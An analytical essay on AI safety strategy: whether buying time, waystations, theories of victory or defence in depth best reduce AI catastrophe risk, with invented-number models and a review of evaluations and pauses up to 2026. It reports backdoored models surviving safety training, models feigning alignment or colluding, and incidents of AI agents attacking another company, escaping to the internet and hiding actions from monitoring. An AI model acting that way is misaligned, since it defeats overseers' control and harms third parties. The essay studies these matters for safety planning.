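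This change responds most directly to the worry about a single path, because it gives many points of intervention and doesn't assume that one of them is the solution. It also suits people who find it easier to describe a particular catastrophe than a particular good future. But the planner still has to judge which links can be broken. The author set aside the first step because economic incentives made preventing AGI seem incredibly unlikely to succeed. Larsen and colleagues would have started with that step, since they proposed delaying it.

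The author recognised a bigger weakness, which is that breaking one story helps only if there aren't many others. They compared this with checking ten lines of a thousand-line program and finding no bug, which should make someone only slightly more confident in the program. A researcher who expects disaster by default has good reason to keep backchaining, because they need a positive account of why an AI system would be safe, while one who expects most things to go well can gain more from removing particular dangers. The story may also be false, so someone who imagines an AI rewriting its own code to remove its constraints might build safeguards against that and leave the real danger untouched.

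Some harms don't fit a story like the one about the bomb. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, points out that the combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, though it is hard to blame any one person or find a moment just before the harm when someone could have stopped it. He expected some risks from AI to be structural in the same way. For instance, competition between companies or countries could make them all accept more danger, even though none of them wants it. He also used smoking as an example of an indirect cause, two years before Hendrycks and Woodside did, arguing that policies to reduce smoking can do more against cancer than money for chemotherapy. People can make such harms less likely even when removing any single cause wouldn't prevent them.

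### Aiming for a place along the way

Joe Carlsmith deals with diffuse causes more directly. In a 2025 essay, the third in a series on how to solve the alignment problem, he separates how hard the problem turns out to be, which nobody controls, from how well civilisation responds. The overall chance of success is the chance of facing each version of the problem multiplied by the chance of coping with it, summed over all versions.

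Suppose the problem has a 50% chance of being easy, a 30% chance of being moderately hard and a 20% chance of being very hard. (These numbers are invented too.) If the chances of coping are 95%, 50% and 5%, the total is

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 63.5%.

A measure that adds 20 percentage points raises the total by 6 points if the gain comes in the moderate case and by 4 if it comes in the very hard case. Carlsmith wants people to look for the improvements that add most to this total. He warns against neglecting easier improvements to put everything into a guarantee that works in the worst case, such as provably safe AI. But he also finds it disturbing that many approaches seem to come with a plan to die if the problem is hard.

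He divides civilisation's ability to cope into three "security factors":

- Safety progress is the ability to develop more capable AI safely.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development is.
- Capability restraint is the ability to hold back when going further would be unsafe.

Each developer has a capability frontier (the most powerful systems it has built) and a safety range (the most powerful systems it could build safely). The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a cave where touching patches of slime releases poison gas. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a torch that reveals it, and capability restraint is the willingness to stand still until the lamp has melted it.

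Buying time is mostly a form of capability restraint, which Carlsmith's framework treats as one of three aims, not as the goal the other two serve. The framework also shows how the three aims depend on one another. A company that is willing to stop but can't tell when its next model will be dangerous may stop too early or too late. Extra time is wasted if nobody uses it to expand the safety range.

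Carlsmith also accommodates Woodside's point that safety depends on what companies adopt as well as what researchers discover. Every developer has its own safety range and makes its own decisions, so a safe method helps little at a company that doesn't use it. Shared research, common testing practices and government enforcement can help many companies at once. All of this draws on what Carlsmith calls "backdrop capacity", which includes education, trustworthy institutions and the ability to resolve conflicts. A planner looking for ways to delay AGI would probably never think of improving education, even though it could affect every factor a little.

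People still need goals for the next few years, so Carlsmith proposes "waystations", intermediate states that plans can aim for. They include a global pause, AI systems that can safely do alignment research, a much better understanding of what goes on inside AI systems, and a strong international coalition that is concerned about safety. Another is much better human labour, for example from a detailed copy of a human brain running on a computer. As he understands it, MIRI's leaders favour a pause followed by enhanced human labour. He is wary of assuming that enhanced people would be safe, because people with human motives might also try to take power if they could.

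A good waystation should make clear why the path gets much easier from there. This test rules out goals that merely sound like progress. For example, a pause that delays AGI passes if researchers will use it to solve a problem they couldn't otherwise have solved in time, but the delay alone isn't enough.

Carlsmith sees no need to choose a single waystation and suggests working towards many at once. In a footnote he criticises the search for a "pivotal act", one decisive action that saves the world. He cites Paul Christiano's argument that no particular act needs to be pivotal, and adds that the necessary improvements can come from many actions by many people. He wasn't replying to Woodside, but they largely agree on this point. He doesn't provide a way to compare the value of work towards different waystations. A funder choosing between a better dangerous-capability test and a campaign for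 a pause can learn from the framework that both matter, but still has to estimate which would do more.

### Naming the end anyway

In *AI governance needs a theory of victory* (2024), the research organisation Convergence Analysis takes nearly the opposite approach, arguing that planners should be clearer about the end they are working towards. A theory of victory has two parts. The "endgame" is a state in which AI poses almost no existential risk, either permanently or for as long as people need to think carefully about what future they want. The strategy is a plausible account of how to reach that state, including what people should do. Hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier that stops AI development doesn't count, because nobody can act on it.

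The organisation rejects the idea that managing risk is an endless process, because if some risk remains every year, catastrophe becomes almost certain given enough time. With a constant 1% risk each year, the chance of surviving a century is about 37%. The organisation wants an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. A constant yearly risk of 0.1% corresponds to a thousand years.

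That is a fair challenge to Woodside's view that safety improves by degrees and there is never a moment when it is solved. But the two views are compatible if safety keeps improving fast enough. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every ten years, the chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is about 82%, although no year brings a sudden change from unsafe to safe. The calculation supports Convergence Analysis on the narrower point that improvement isn't enough if it levels off at a low but steady risk.

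Convergence Analysis considers three candidate theories: an international moratorium on AI beyond some threshold, an "AI leviathan" that uses advanced AI to enforce limits on everyone else's AI, and defensive acceleration, or developing defensive technology faster than offensive technology. It doesn't choose between them. It says a theory should hold up across different scenarios and will therefore probably be a set of conditional plans, such as one for slow AI improvement and another for sudden improvement. Its earlier *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommended testing strategies against several plausible futures.

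When no theory is clearly best, Convergence Analysis suggests preferring work that supports several of them, such as raising public awareness and making governance organisations more capable. Both are contributing factors, although it uses a different name for them. Its chess example also favours indirect work more than it intends. New players often learn the London system, an arrangement of pieces they can set up without thinking much about each reply, and Convergence Analysis uses this to show that pursuing a positive goal is easier than avoiding many separate traps. But the London system is an opening that gives the player a solid position from which many different games can follow, so it is closer to a waystation than to an endgame.

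Thinking through to the end reveals problems that people can miss when they aim only for a waystation. A commenter on the post pointed out that better algorithms could eventually let a laptop run a dangerous model. A permanent moratorium would then require control over personal computers, whereas controlling data centres might be enough for a pause of 10 or 20 years. Somebody aiming only for "a halt" might not notice that these are very different projects. The same commenter considered an AI leviathan the only workable route to a future in which humanity expands beyond Earth. They wanted people to abandon defensive acceleration, partly because many steps towards it would work against a leviathan. When routes conflict like this, it isn't always possible to keep them all open.

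Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues try to make the rival visions easier to compare in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*. They consider takeover by misaligned AI, war, and the concentration of power in a small group, and argue that the policies people should pursue depend greatly on their vision. Winter and Bullock (2026) propose an approach in *Radical Optionality* that requires less agreement about the end goal. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building the capacity to deal with it later.

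### Work without a fixed target

Convergence Analysis uses the history of nuclear weapons to show that theories of victory are possible. After 1945, some scientists wanted international control of the bomb, and Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its temporary monopoly to force other countries to disarm. Dafoe had drawn a different lesson from the same years, predicting that any blueprint for the international control of AI written many years in advance would almost certainly fail. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see the need for global control. But the attempt to achieve it in 1945–46 depended on things nobody could have planned for decades earlier, including espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe and the personalities of the people in charge.

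Dafoe still thought that trying to write one was worthwhile, because people learn from the attempt. In his model, research produces assets that later help someone make an important decision well. The "product model" of research counts mainly the written answer to a specific question, as with research that leads to a vaccine. Dafoe preferred a "field-building model", which also counts the expertise, contacts, credibility and junior researchers that the work produces. He guessed that these other assets made up roughly 80% of the value of AI governance research, and a lower share, but still above half, for technical safety research.

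The 80% figure is an impression with no data behind it, and Dafoe belonged to the field he wanted to build. His nuclear example supports the general idea better. Officials who had to respond to the bomb needed advisers who understood both physics and diplomacy, and couldn't train them in a few weeks.

Much of this work is forward-chaining, since a researcher builds knowledge and waits to see which decision it will be needed for. But Dafoe still reasons backwards from good decisions by company leaders, generals or heads of state to what those people will need, without specifying which decision it will be. He also thought that the product model becomes more suitable as a problem gets clearer and more urgent, the extreme case being when someone has to draft the constitution of a new institution. The argument for leaving the target open is therefore weaker close to a decision, such as when a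 regulator needs an answer this month.

A commenter in the 2022 thread went further and argued that a good portion of alignment researchers should not focus on any particular theory of change. They cited Thomas Kuhn's view, as they understood it, that fields make little progress when they concentrate on practical questions. Twentieth-century physicists followed gaps in their theories and learned a great deal, while nutrition researchers kept asking what people should eat and, in the commenter's view, learned less. The physicist Richard Feynman was once unable to work on anything important until he started playing with problems for fun. The commenter suggested that if nobody can yet see a clear way to make AI safe, the field may first need to grow through curiosity.

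The comparison between physics and nutrition is weaker than it looks, because the fields differ in more than their choice of questions. Physicists can repeat a clean experiment thousands of times, while nutrition researchers can't control what people eat for thirty years. Still, Feynman's experience suggests that asking every week whether one's work will save the world can make the work worse.

The same commenter gave a good reason not to choose research problems by curiosity alone. They said virologists were curious about problems they could study with the tools of molecular biology, but much less curious about how viruses travel through the air, which matters more for stopping a pandemic. Some also did dangerous experiments to make viruses more transmissible or harmful because the results were interesting. AI safety researchers could likewise keep working on whatever their tools make easy,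 as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did with sparse autoencoders.

The commenter proposed different requirements for different projects. Funders should support curious researchers whose work is unlikely to make AI systems much more capable, even if nobody can say how the results will help. Researchers whose work could greatly increase capabilities should have to give a clear theory of change before they get funding. Some people should also look for problems by working back from the outcome, so that subjects like airborne transmission don't go unstudied just because nobody finds them interesting.

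## When a single aim is a fair summary and when it misleads

Two people can agree on what a project would do but disagree on how much it would help, because they have different views of how the causes of a good outcome combine. A planner loses little by treating one condition as the whole aim if that condition is holding everything else back, but will regularly choose the wrong project this way if several conditions are weak. Much of Woodside's disagreement with Larsen and colleagues is about whether AI safety has one weak condition or several.

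### A model with three conditions

Suppose AI development turns out well only if somebody finds a method of making dangerous AI safe in time, developers adopt it, and it keeps working on the systems they build afterwards. Let *S* be the chance that somebody finds the method in time, *A* the chance that developers adopt it once it exists, and *R* the chance that it keeps working once they have adopted it. Then

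chance of success = *S* × *A* × *R*.

All the numbers that follow are invented. Start with *S* = 0.4, *A* = 0.5 and *R* = 0.8, which gives a 16% chance of success, and imagine a funder who can pay for one of three projects:

| Project | *S* | *A* | *R* | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 16.0% |
| Pure delay | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 20.0% |
| Coordination between developers, which buys half as much time | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 23.4% |
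| Delay that costs cautious developers their lead | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 14.0% |

A funder who ranks these projects by how much time they add will put coordination last, although it does the most good. They will also give the same rank to pure delay and to delay that makes cautious developers lose their lead, although the second kind is worse than doing nothing. It makes researchers more likely to find the method, but it also makes the first company to reach dangerous AI less likely to use it.

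The coordination project can beat pure delay with a small effect on adoption, since it needs to raise *A* from 50% to at least 56%. Delay becomes harmful if losing the lead pushes *A* below 40%.

Now suppose that *S* is only 0.1, while *A* and *R* are both 0.95. The chance of success is about 9%, and a delay that lifts *S* to 0.2 doubles it to 18%. A coordination project that gains half as much time lifts *S* to 0.15. Even if it also made adoption certain, the chance of success would be only about 14%. Ranking the projects by time gained gives the right answer here, so the funder could ignore adoption.

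The two cases differ in how much the chance of success rises when one condition becomes a percentage point more likely. Raising *S* by one point adds *A* × *R* points to the chance of success. With the original numbers, that is 0.40 points, compared with 0.32 for *A* and 0.20 for *R*. With the second set of numbers, it is 0.90 points for *S* and less than 0.10 for either of the others. A condition that matters this much more than the rest is a bottleneck, so finding a method is a bottleneck in the second case, while the first case has none.

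Even a real bottleneck may be the wrong thing to work on if it is too hard to widen. Suppose that, with the second set of numbers, a million dollars would raise *S* by a tenth of a percentage point or *A* by two points. Spending the money on adoption would do about twice as much good, because adoption is easier to raise.

Time can also be a fair summary when it isn't a bottleneck, if the projects being compared have similar effects on everything else. It is reasonable to compare two ways of campaigning for the same law by how much delay each would bring. Delay alone is not a reasonable basis for choosing between that campaign and a retreat for the staff of competing companies, because the retreat may change what those companies are willing to adopt.

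### What the multiplication leaves out

Multiplying the three chances assumes that success requires somebody to find a method and developers to use it, but there may be other routes. If there is a 30% chance that AI turns out safe without any special method, the 16%, 20% and 23.4% in the table become about 41%, 44% and 46%. The order is the same, but the choice of project matters less. A campaign that might lead to a permanent ban on dangerous AI is harder to fit into this calculation, since the ban could succeed even if nobody ever found a method.

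The three conditions also affect one another. A method that makes an AI system half as useful may count as a discovery, but few companies would want it. Researchers with an extra year might spend it reducing that loss of usefulness, in which case delay would raise *A* as well as *S*. The table omits this possibility, so it may understate the value of pure delay.

A single probability of adoption doesn't show how many developers have to adopt the method. If six companies could each cause a catastrophe, and each has a 90% chance of adopting the method, the chance that all six do so is only about 53% if they decide independently. If one law would bind all six, and it has a 90% chance of passing and working, the chance is 90%. A single probability of reliability has a similar problem, because the method has to keep working on each new generation of models.

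Finally, the model treats success as all or nothing, although Woodside thought safety came in degrees. The model also has no feedback. A company that adopts one safety method may learn from it and find a better one, or its managers may decide the problem is solved and cut the research budget.

For these reasons, the totals are nearly useless as forecasts. Comparing the projects is still useful, because it shows which beliefs would justify ranking them by time. Larsen and colleagues stated some of their own beliefs of this kind.

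### One missing method or many weak links

They thought most of the danger came from having no solution to alignment, which in the model means that *S* is low while *A* and *R* are fairly high. This explains why they were willing to give up some chance of adoption for a better chance of finding a solution. If delay doubles *S* from 0.1 to 0.2, adoption can fall from 95% to just under 48% before the delay does net harm. If delay raises *S* from 0.4 to 0.5, it does net harm once adoption falls by more than a fifth.

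But Larsen and colleagues also guessed that OpenAI or DeepMind had only about a 20% chance of using each safety measure that Holden Karnofsky had described. If *A* is 0.2, *S* is 0.1 and *R* is 0.95, the chance of success is 1.9%, and a delay that doubles *S* raises it to 3.8%. A coordination project that gains half as much time and raises adoption by 15 percentage points, as in the table, raises it to 5%. So their estimate of adoption may count against ranking projects by the time they gain, even though their belief about where the danger lies supports it.

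They could reply that Karnofsky's measures were stopgaps for a company that had to act very soon, and that companies would adopt a real solution much more readily. That is plausible if the solution takes few resources to use. Treating time as the whole aim therefore means assuming both that a solution is missing and that it will take few resources to use once found.

Some researchers think a working method in every company would still not be enough. Many accounts of catastrophe from AI describe a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this "decisive" risk and contrasts it with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock, which a healthier society might have survived, causes an irreversible collapse. She compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions,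 which each seem minor but together change the climate.

She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and people with little expertise use AI to design pathogens. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. Each of these problems might be manageable alone, but they make one another worse. The scenario shows how such a collapse could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

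A threshold represents this kind of danger better than multiplying chances does. Suppose a society can absorb 10 units of strain, and five problems each add 2.4, for a total of 12. Eliminating any one problem or reducing all five by a fifth would bring the total down to 9.6. No single problem is a bottleneck, so the best plan is whichever reduction is easiest. In real cases, Kasirzadeh expects the problems to amplify one another, so removing one could also reduce the strain from the others.

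*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower loss of control. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. They also depend on people's work, which gives them a reason to keep people alive and fairly content even when nobody is steering.

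The paper uses coffee as an example. A huge number of people grow, ship and brew it, mostly out of self-interest, and customers buy it with money they mainly earn by working. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. If AI does most of the work, workers no longer receive most of the income, and companies have less reason to make what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

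These changes are hard to resist because they reinforce one another. A company that insists on close human supervision may lose business to one that doesn't. The winners can spend their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, so voters who want to protect human jobs have to act through a political system in which they are losing influence. Because all of this can happen without an AI system disobeying anybody, Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the wider problem.

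If they are right, the model needs another condition. Let *H* be the chance that people keep enough influence over their economies, cultures and governments, and suppose it is 0.5. The original 16% then falls to 8%, and pure delay raises it to 10%. A project that only raises *H* to 0.65 gives 10.4%, slightly more than pure delay, but someone who ranks projects by how much time they add would score it zero.

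Delay might also help people keep their influence, since it gives regulators time to catch up, but this depends on the kind of delay. A pause in training more powerful models leaves companies free to replace workers with the models they already have. A single company that slows down may lose its place to another.

Accounts like these also change where people would look for useful work. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a gradual loss of control has no single agent or defining event, so much of the risk management has to happen after AI is in wide use. That work includes managing how AI enters society and making sure people's basic needs are met if they lose their jobs. Someone who backchains from "researchers find a method in time" is unlikely to think of income support.

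Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks both gradual accounts are incomplete because they depict a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In his view, they include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would restrain it. People act on what they believe is happening, and this can change the outcome. If enough customers believe a healthy bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs or their vote may organise against it long before it could.

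This criticism is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and give reasons why this might not work. Kasirzadeh describes citizens resisting surveillance and governments responding by watching them more closely. But neither says much about successful resistance, of which history has many examples. It is an open question whether an unrestrained slide or an effective backlash is more likely, and nobody has a good way to estimate the probabilities.

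Public opposition to AI could make a planner's list of weak links shorter or longer. The public might protect some human roles without help from people in AI safety, for instance by refusing to let AI judge criminal trials. But Jedlička also expects that AI could provoke major social conflict, a new danger that could begin before very powerful AI exists. A list of weak links drawn up today may therefore be wrong in ten years, and so may a single aim.

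### Whether to spread the effort

Hendrycks and Woodside thought that many factors multiply together in AI safety, and concluded that the field should spread its effort across them. Besides technical methods, they listed what a safe system costs, whether a developer with a good safety culture builds AGI first, and whether somebody else builds an unsafe version. They wrote that working only on the most important factor essentially sets all the others to zero.

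This exaggerates the point. In the model above, adoption stays at 50% if nobody in AI safety works on it, because companies have their own reasons to adopt some methods. Multiplication alone also gives little reason to spread effort. Suppose the field can add a total of 20 percentage points to *S* and *A*, starting from 0.4 and 0.5. If it puts all of them into *S*, the chance of success is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24%. The best split brings both to 0.55 and gives 24.2%. Splitting becomes much more attractive if the first few points in each are easy to gain and the later ones are hard.

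Hendrycks and Woodside's other argument was that a research field should diversify, as investors do. An individual researcher can sensibly specialise in whichever approach looks best, but if the whole field does so and the approach fails, the field fails too. Their example was reinforcement learning, which took up a very large share of AI safety researchers' effort until a few years before 2022. Much of the wider AI field was working on other kinds of deep learning, which later looked at least as promising, and safety researchers had to catch up.

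A commenter thought the analogy was mistaken. Investors will accept a lower average return to reduce variance, meaning how widely their returns might vary. The commenter argued that the goal in AI safety is to make an existential catastrophe as unlikely as possible, and that variance probably doesn't matter.

The commenter's point holds mathematically when there are only two outcomes. If *p* is the chance that humanity avoids catastrophe, the variance of the outcome is *p* × (1 − *p*). Two plans with the same chance of avoiding catastrophe therefore have the same variance, unlike two funds with the same average return, whose variances can differ widely. A planner has no reason to accept a slightly lower chance of survival to reduce variance, because that only makes the plan worse.

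Spreading effort can still be right if it raises the chance of success. The commenter thought this depended mainly on how much each extra person adds and on what each person is good at. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a field has 100 researchers and two approaches, either of which would be enough to make AI safe. The favourite approach has a 30% chance of working with 50 people and a 40% chance with all 100. The alternative has a 20% chance with 50. Splitting the researchers evenly gives a 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44% chance that at least one approach works, compared with 40% if everyone works on the favourite, assuming the two succeed or fail independently.

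The answer changes if half-finished research is almost useless. Suppose 100 people still give the favourite a 40% chance of success, but 50 people give it only 10% and the other 50 give the alternative 5%. Splitting the field then lowers the chance that at least one succeeds to about 14.5%. The commenter thought this could well be the real situation, because alignment work may reduce the risk only once it is fully mature, and getting there may be very hard. In that case the field should concentrate on one approach.

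The commenter expected that while an approach has very few people, each new person adds more than the last, because research is hard to do alone. Once it has many, each new person adds less. AI safety was so small compared with the rest of machine learning that it was hard to say how many people an approach would need before this change came. Similarly, Hendrycks and Woodside warned that if everyone picks the area they consider most important, and most of them agree, too many people will end up in a few areas, where each additional person contributes less.

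Differences in what people are good at can also add variety to a field. The commenter was much more productive in interpretability than in anything else they had tried. If others are equally uneven and everyone does what they do best, the field will have some variety without anyone planning it.

The commenter was most persuaded by the argument that a field learns more by trying several approaches. Suppose exactly one of two approaches can work, nobody knows which, and researchers have ten years. If they all choose one now, they have a 50% chance of wasting all ten years. If they split evenly for a year, learn which approach works and then all switch to it, they will put 95% of their effort into the right one. This is a reason to spread effort for a while and then concentrate it. The argument assumes that a year's work will reveal the answer, but Larsen and colleagues admitted that alignment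 researchers get poor feedback on whether their ideas are any good.

On balance, the commenter agreed with Hendrycks and Woodside about what the field should do, but not about why. The reason matters to funders deciding how many approaches to support. Those who want a varied portfolio for its own sake may support a tenth approach because it differs from the other nine, while those who want the best chance of avoiding catastrophe will ask what they might learn from it, or whether it could succeed where the others fail.

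### Approaches that fail together

In the example with 100 researchers, splitting the field was better because the alternative might work when the favourite didn't. The two chances add up to 50%, but this double-counts the cases in which both work. If both work 6% of the time, as they would if they were independent, the chance that at least one works is 44%. If both work more than 10% of the time, that chance falls below the 40% from concentrating everyone on the favourite. For splitting to do at least as well as concentrating, the favourite must therefore fail in at least half of the cases in which the alternative succeeds.

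Breadth-first plans and "defence in depth" rely on the same kind of independence. Defence in depth means using several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses. OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how far it is likely to work for alignment.

Ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion if their failures are independent. But if all ten fail in exactly the same situations, the risk is 10%, which is worse than using a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

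A 2024 experiment showed that safety techniques can fail together. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model with a hidden trigger that made it misbehave whenever a certain text appeared in its instructions. They then applied three standard kinds of safety training, including training on human feedback and on examples designed to provoke bad behaviour. All three together could fail to remove the trigger.

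Dung and Mai took seven alignment techniques and asked which of seven conditions could make each one fail:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more common.
- AI feedback: another AI system does the rating, using written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will generalise beyond the supervisor's mistakes.
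- Debate: AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Iterated amplification: a person divides a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then trains those systems on the combined result, and repeats the process.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
- Scientist AI: a proposed kind of system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

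Their answers come from reasoning about how each technique works and from the existing literature, not from new experiments. They describe the analysis as highly exploratory and uncertain.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat |
| --- | --- |
| Developers can't or won't pay the extra cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; unclear for debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate, Scientist AI |
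| Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, representation engineering, possibly iterated amplification |
| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate, possibly iterated amplification; unclear for Scientist AI |
| Training on something narrow, such as insecure computer code, makes a model behave badly in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
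| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Good behaviour in training turns into something dangerous in new situations | All except Scientist AI |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the cheapest techniques to use, but five of the seven conditions could make all three fail. A company that already uses one of them therefore gains relatively little protection by adding the others. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. For example, debate might expose a model pretending to be aligned, and representation engineering doesn't depend on people being able to judge the model's work. The main condition that could make both fail is that good behaviour in training generalises badly.

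Dung and Mai infer that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different situations from existing methods to a more reliable one that fails in the same situations. Suppose a company's existing methods fail 10% of the time. If a new method fails only 5% of the time, but always when the existing methods do, there is a 5% chance that they all fail together. With a method that fails 30% of the time, independently of the others, that chance is 3%.

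The study shows which techniques could fail under the same conditions, but not how often they would. A condition shared by several techniques may be very unlikely, and two techniques with the same weakness may still fail on different occasions. The count for iterated amplification is also questionable, because Dung and Mai say it has one of the lowest numbers of failure conditions, but their discussion of it raises four, compared with two for representation engineering. They left out monitoring, dangerous-capability tests and governance, which they consider promising additional layers because these work so differently from the techniques they studied. Some techniques may also be incompatible. Debate and iterated amplification, for instance, assume that a system learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, whereas most current models learn most of their abilities first.

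Dung and Mai's results matter to the choice between a single aim and several, because the techniques with the most distinctive weaknesses tend to require the largest sacrifices from developers. They expect Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so a company worried about its competitors would have a strong reason not to use it. More research time could therefore raise *S* by producing a method that companies are unlikely to adopt. Dung and Mai conclude that it is crucial to make developers more willing and able to make such sacrifices for safety, and they suggest that publicly funded projects could develop methods that companies won't.

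Their analysis also gives a reason to slow AI down that doesn't depend on what researchers discover in the meantime. They think sudden jumps in capability could cause AI feedback and weak-to-strong training to fail, because a model may be unable to give useful feedback to a much more capable successor. Steadier progress could therefore make both methods more reliable. In the model, that kind of slowdown raises *R*, a benefit that a planner who counts only the extra research time would miss.

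## What work meant to buy time has achieved since 2022

In 2022, Larsen and colleagues hoped that a safety test might alarm several AI companies into slowing down, which could postpone AGI by years. By December 2026, AI companies had given outside evaluators access to their models, written rules about what to do with test results, and held back training runs and releases. But the delays they disclosed mostly lasted weeks or a few months. The companies attributed the main delays to accidents, internal tests or management decisions, and none of them to an outside evaluator's findings.

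### Evaluations

Beth Barnes started her evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Its best-known early test was of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that the testers found the model ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources without help. A reassuring result gives a company no reason to wait, so this test could hardly have bought any time. Later that year the project became an independent organisation called METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research.

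Barnes's team also promoted "responsible scaling policies", in which a company states in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards it would need before going further. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar frameworks by May 2024. On paper, these policies required companies to respond to a worrying test result with better safeguards or a pause. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would substantially help people make biological or similar weapons, so it released the model with stricter protections. The evaluation may also have delayed the release while engineers prepared the protections, but outsiders can't tell.

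In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under its new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge had been the clearest written link between a bad test result and a delay. It failed for a reason Larsen and colleagues had worried about, that a company in a race may refuse to slow down.

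In September of the same year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They had started work by November. Their job is broader than the one Larsen and colleagues had in mind for Barnes's project. Testing a finished model may reveal a reason to stop its release, but evaluators who work inside the company can also notice that staff are ignoring a rule.

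Anthropic recently gave METR's researchers such access, letting them review internal data and interview staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI.

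METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The review led to repairs, but there is no sign that it delayed anything.

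### What the companies held back

Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged these delays:

| Company | What it held back | How long | What prompted the delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Release of the first Claude | About six months, until March 2023 | Its own doubts about the model's safety |
| Anthropic | The model Mythos | February to June 2026 | Its own decision |
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, announced in August 2026 | Its agents' attack on another company |
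| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October 2026 | A research model that got onto the internet |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October 2026, then shelved | Internal tests and its researchers' concerns |
| Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, from November 2026 | Its own decision to require better security and alignment |

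The first delay can't be a result of the proposal to buy time. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure of the safety properties of such a new technology. Counting back from March 2023, the delay began before Larsen and colleagues published their essay. The dates for Mythos come from a post by Amodei on X, quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months by waiting.

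OpenAI paused some of its training after a swarm of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that for two weeks the company stopped the training that prepares its latest models for release, and that it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the faults they had used and resumed training.

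The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to what Larsen and colleagues described. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's researchers had voiced concerns. The people in charge believed a test that revealed a danger, and they held the model back despite the disadvantages. The main difference from the 2022 account is that the company's own staff ran the tests.

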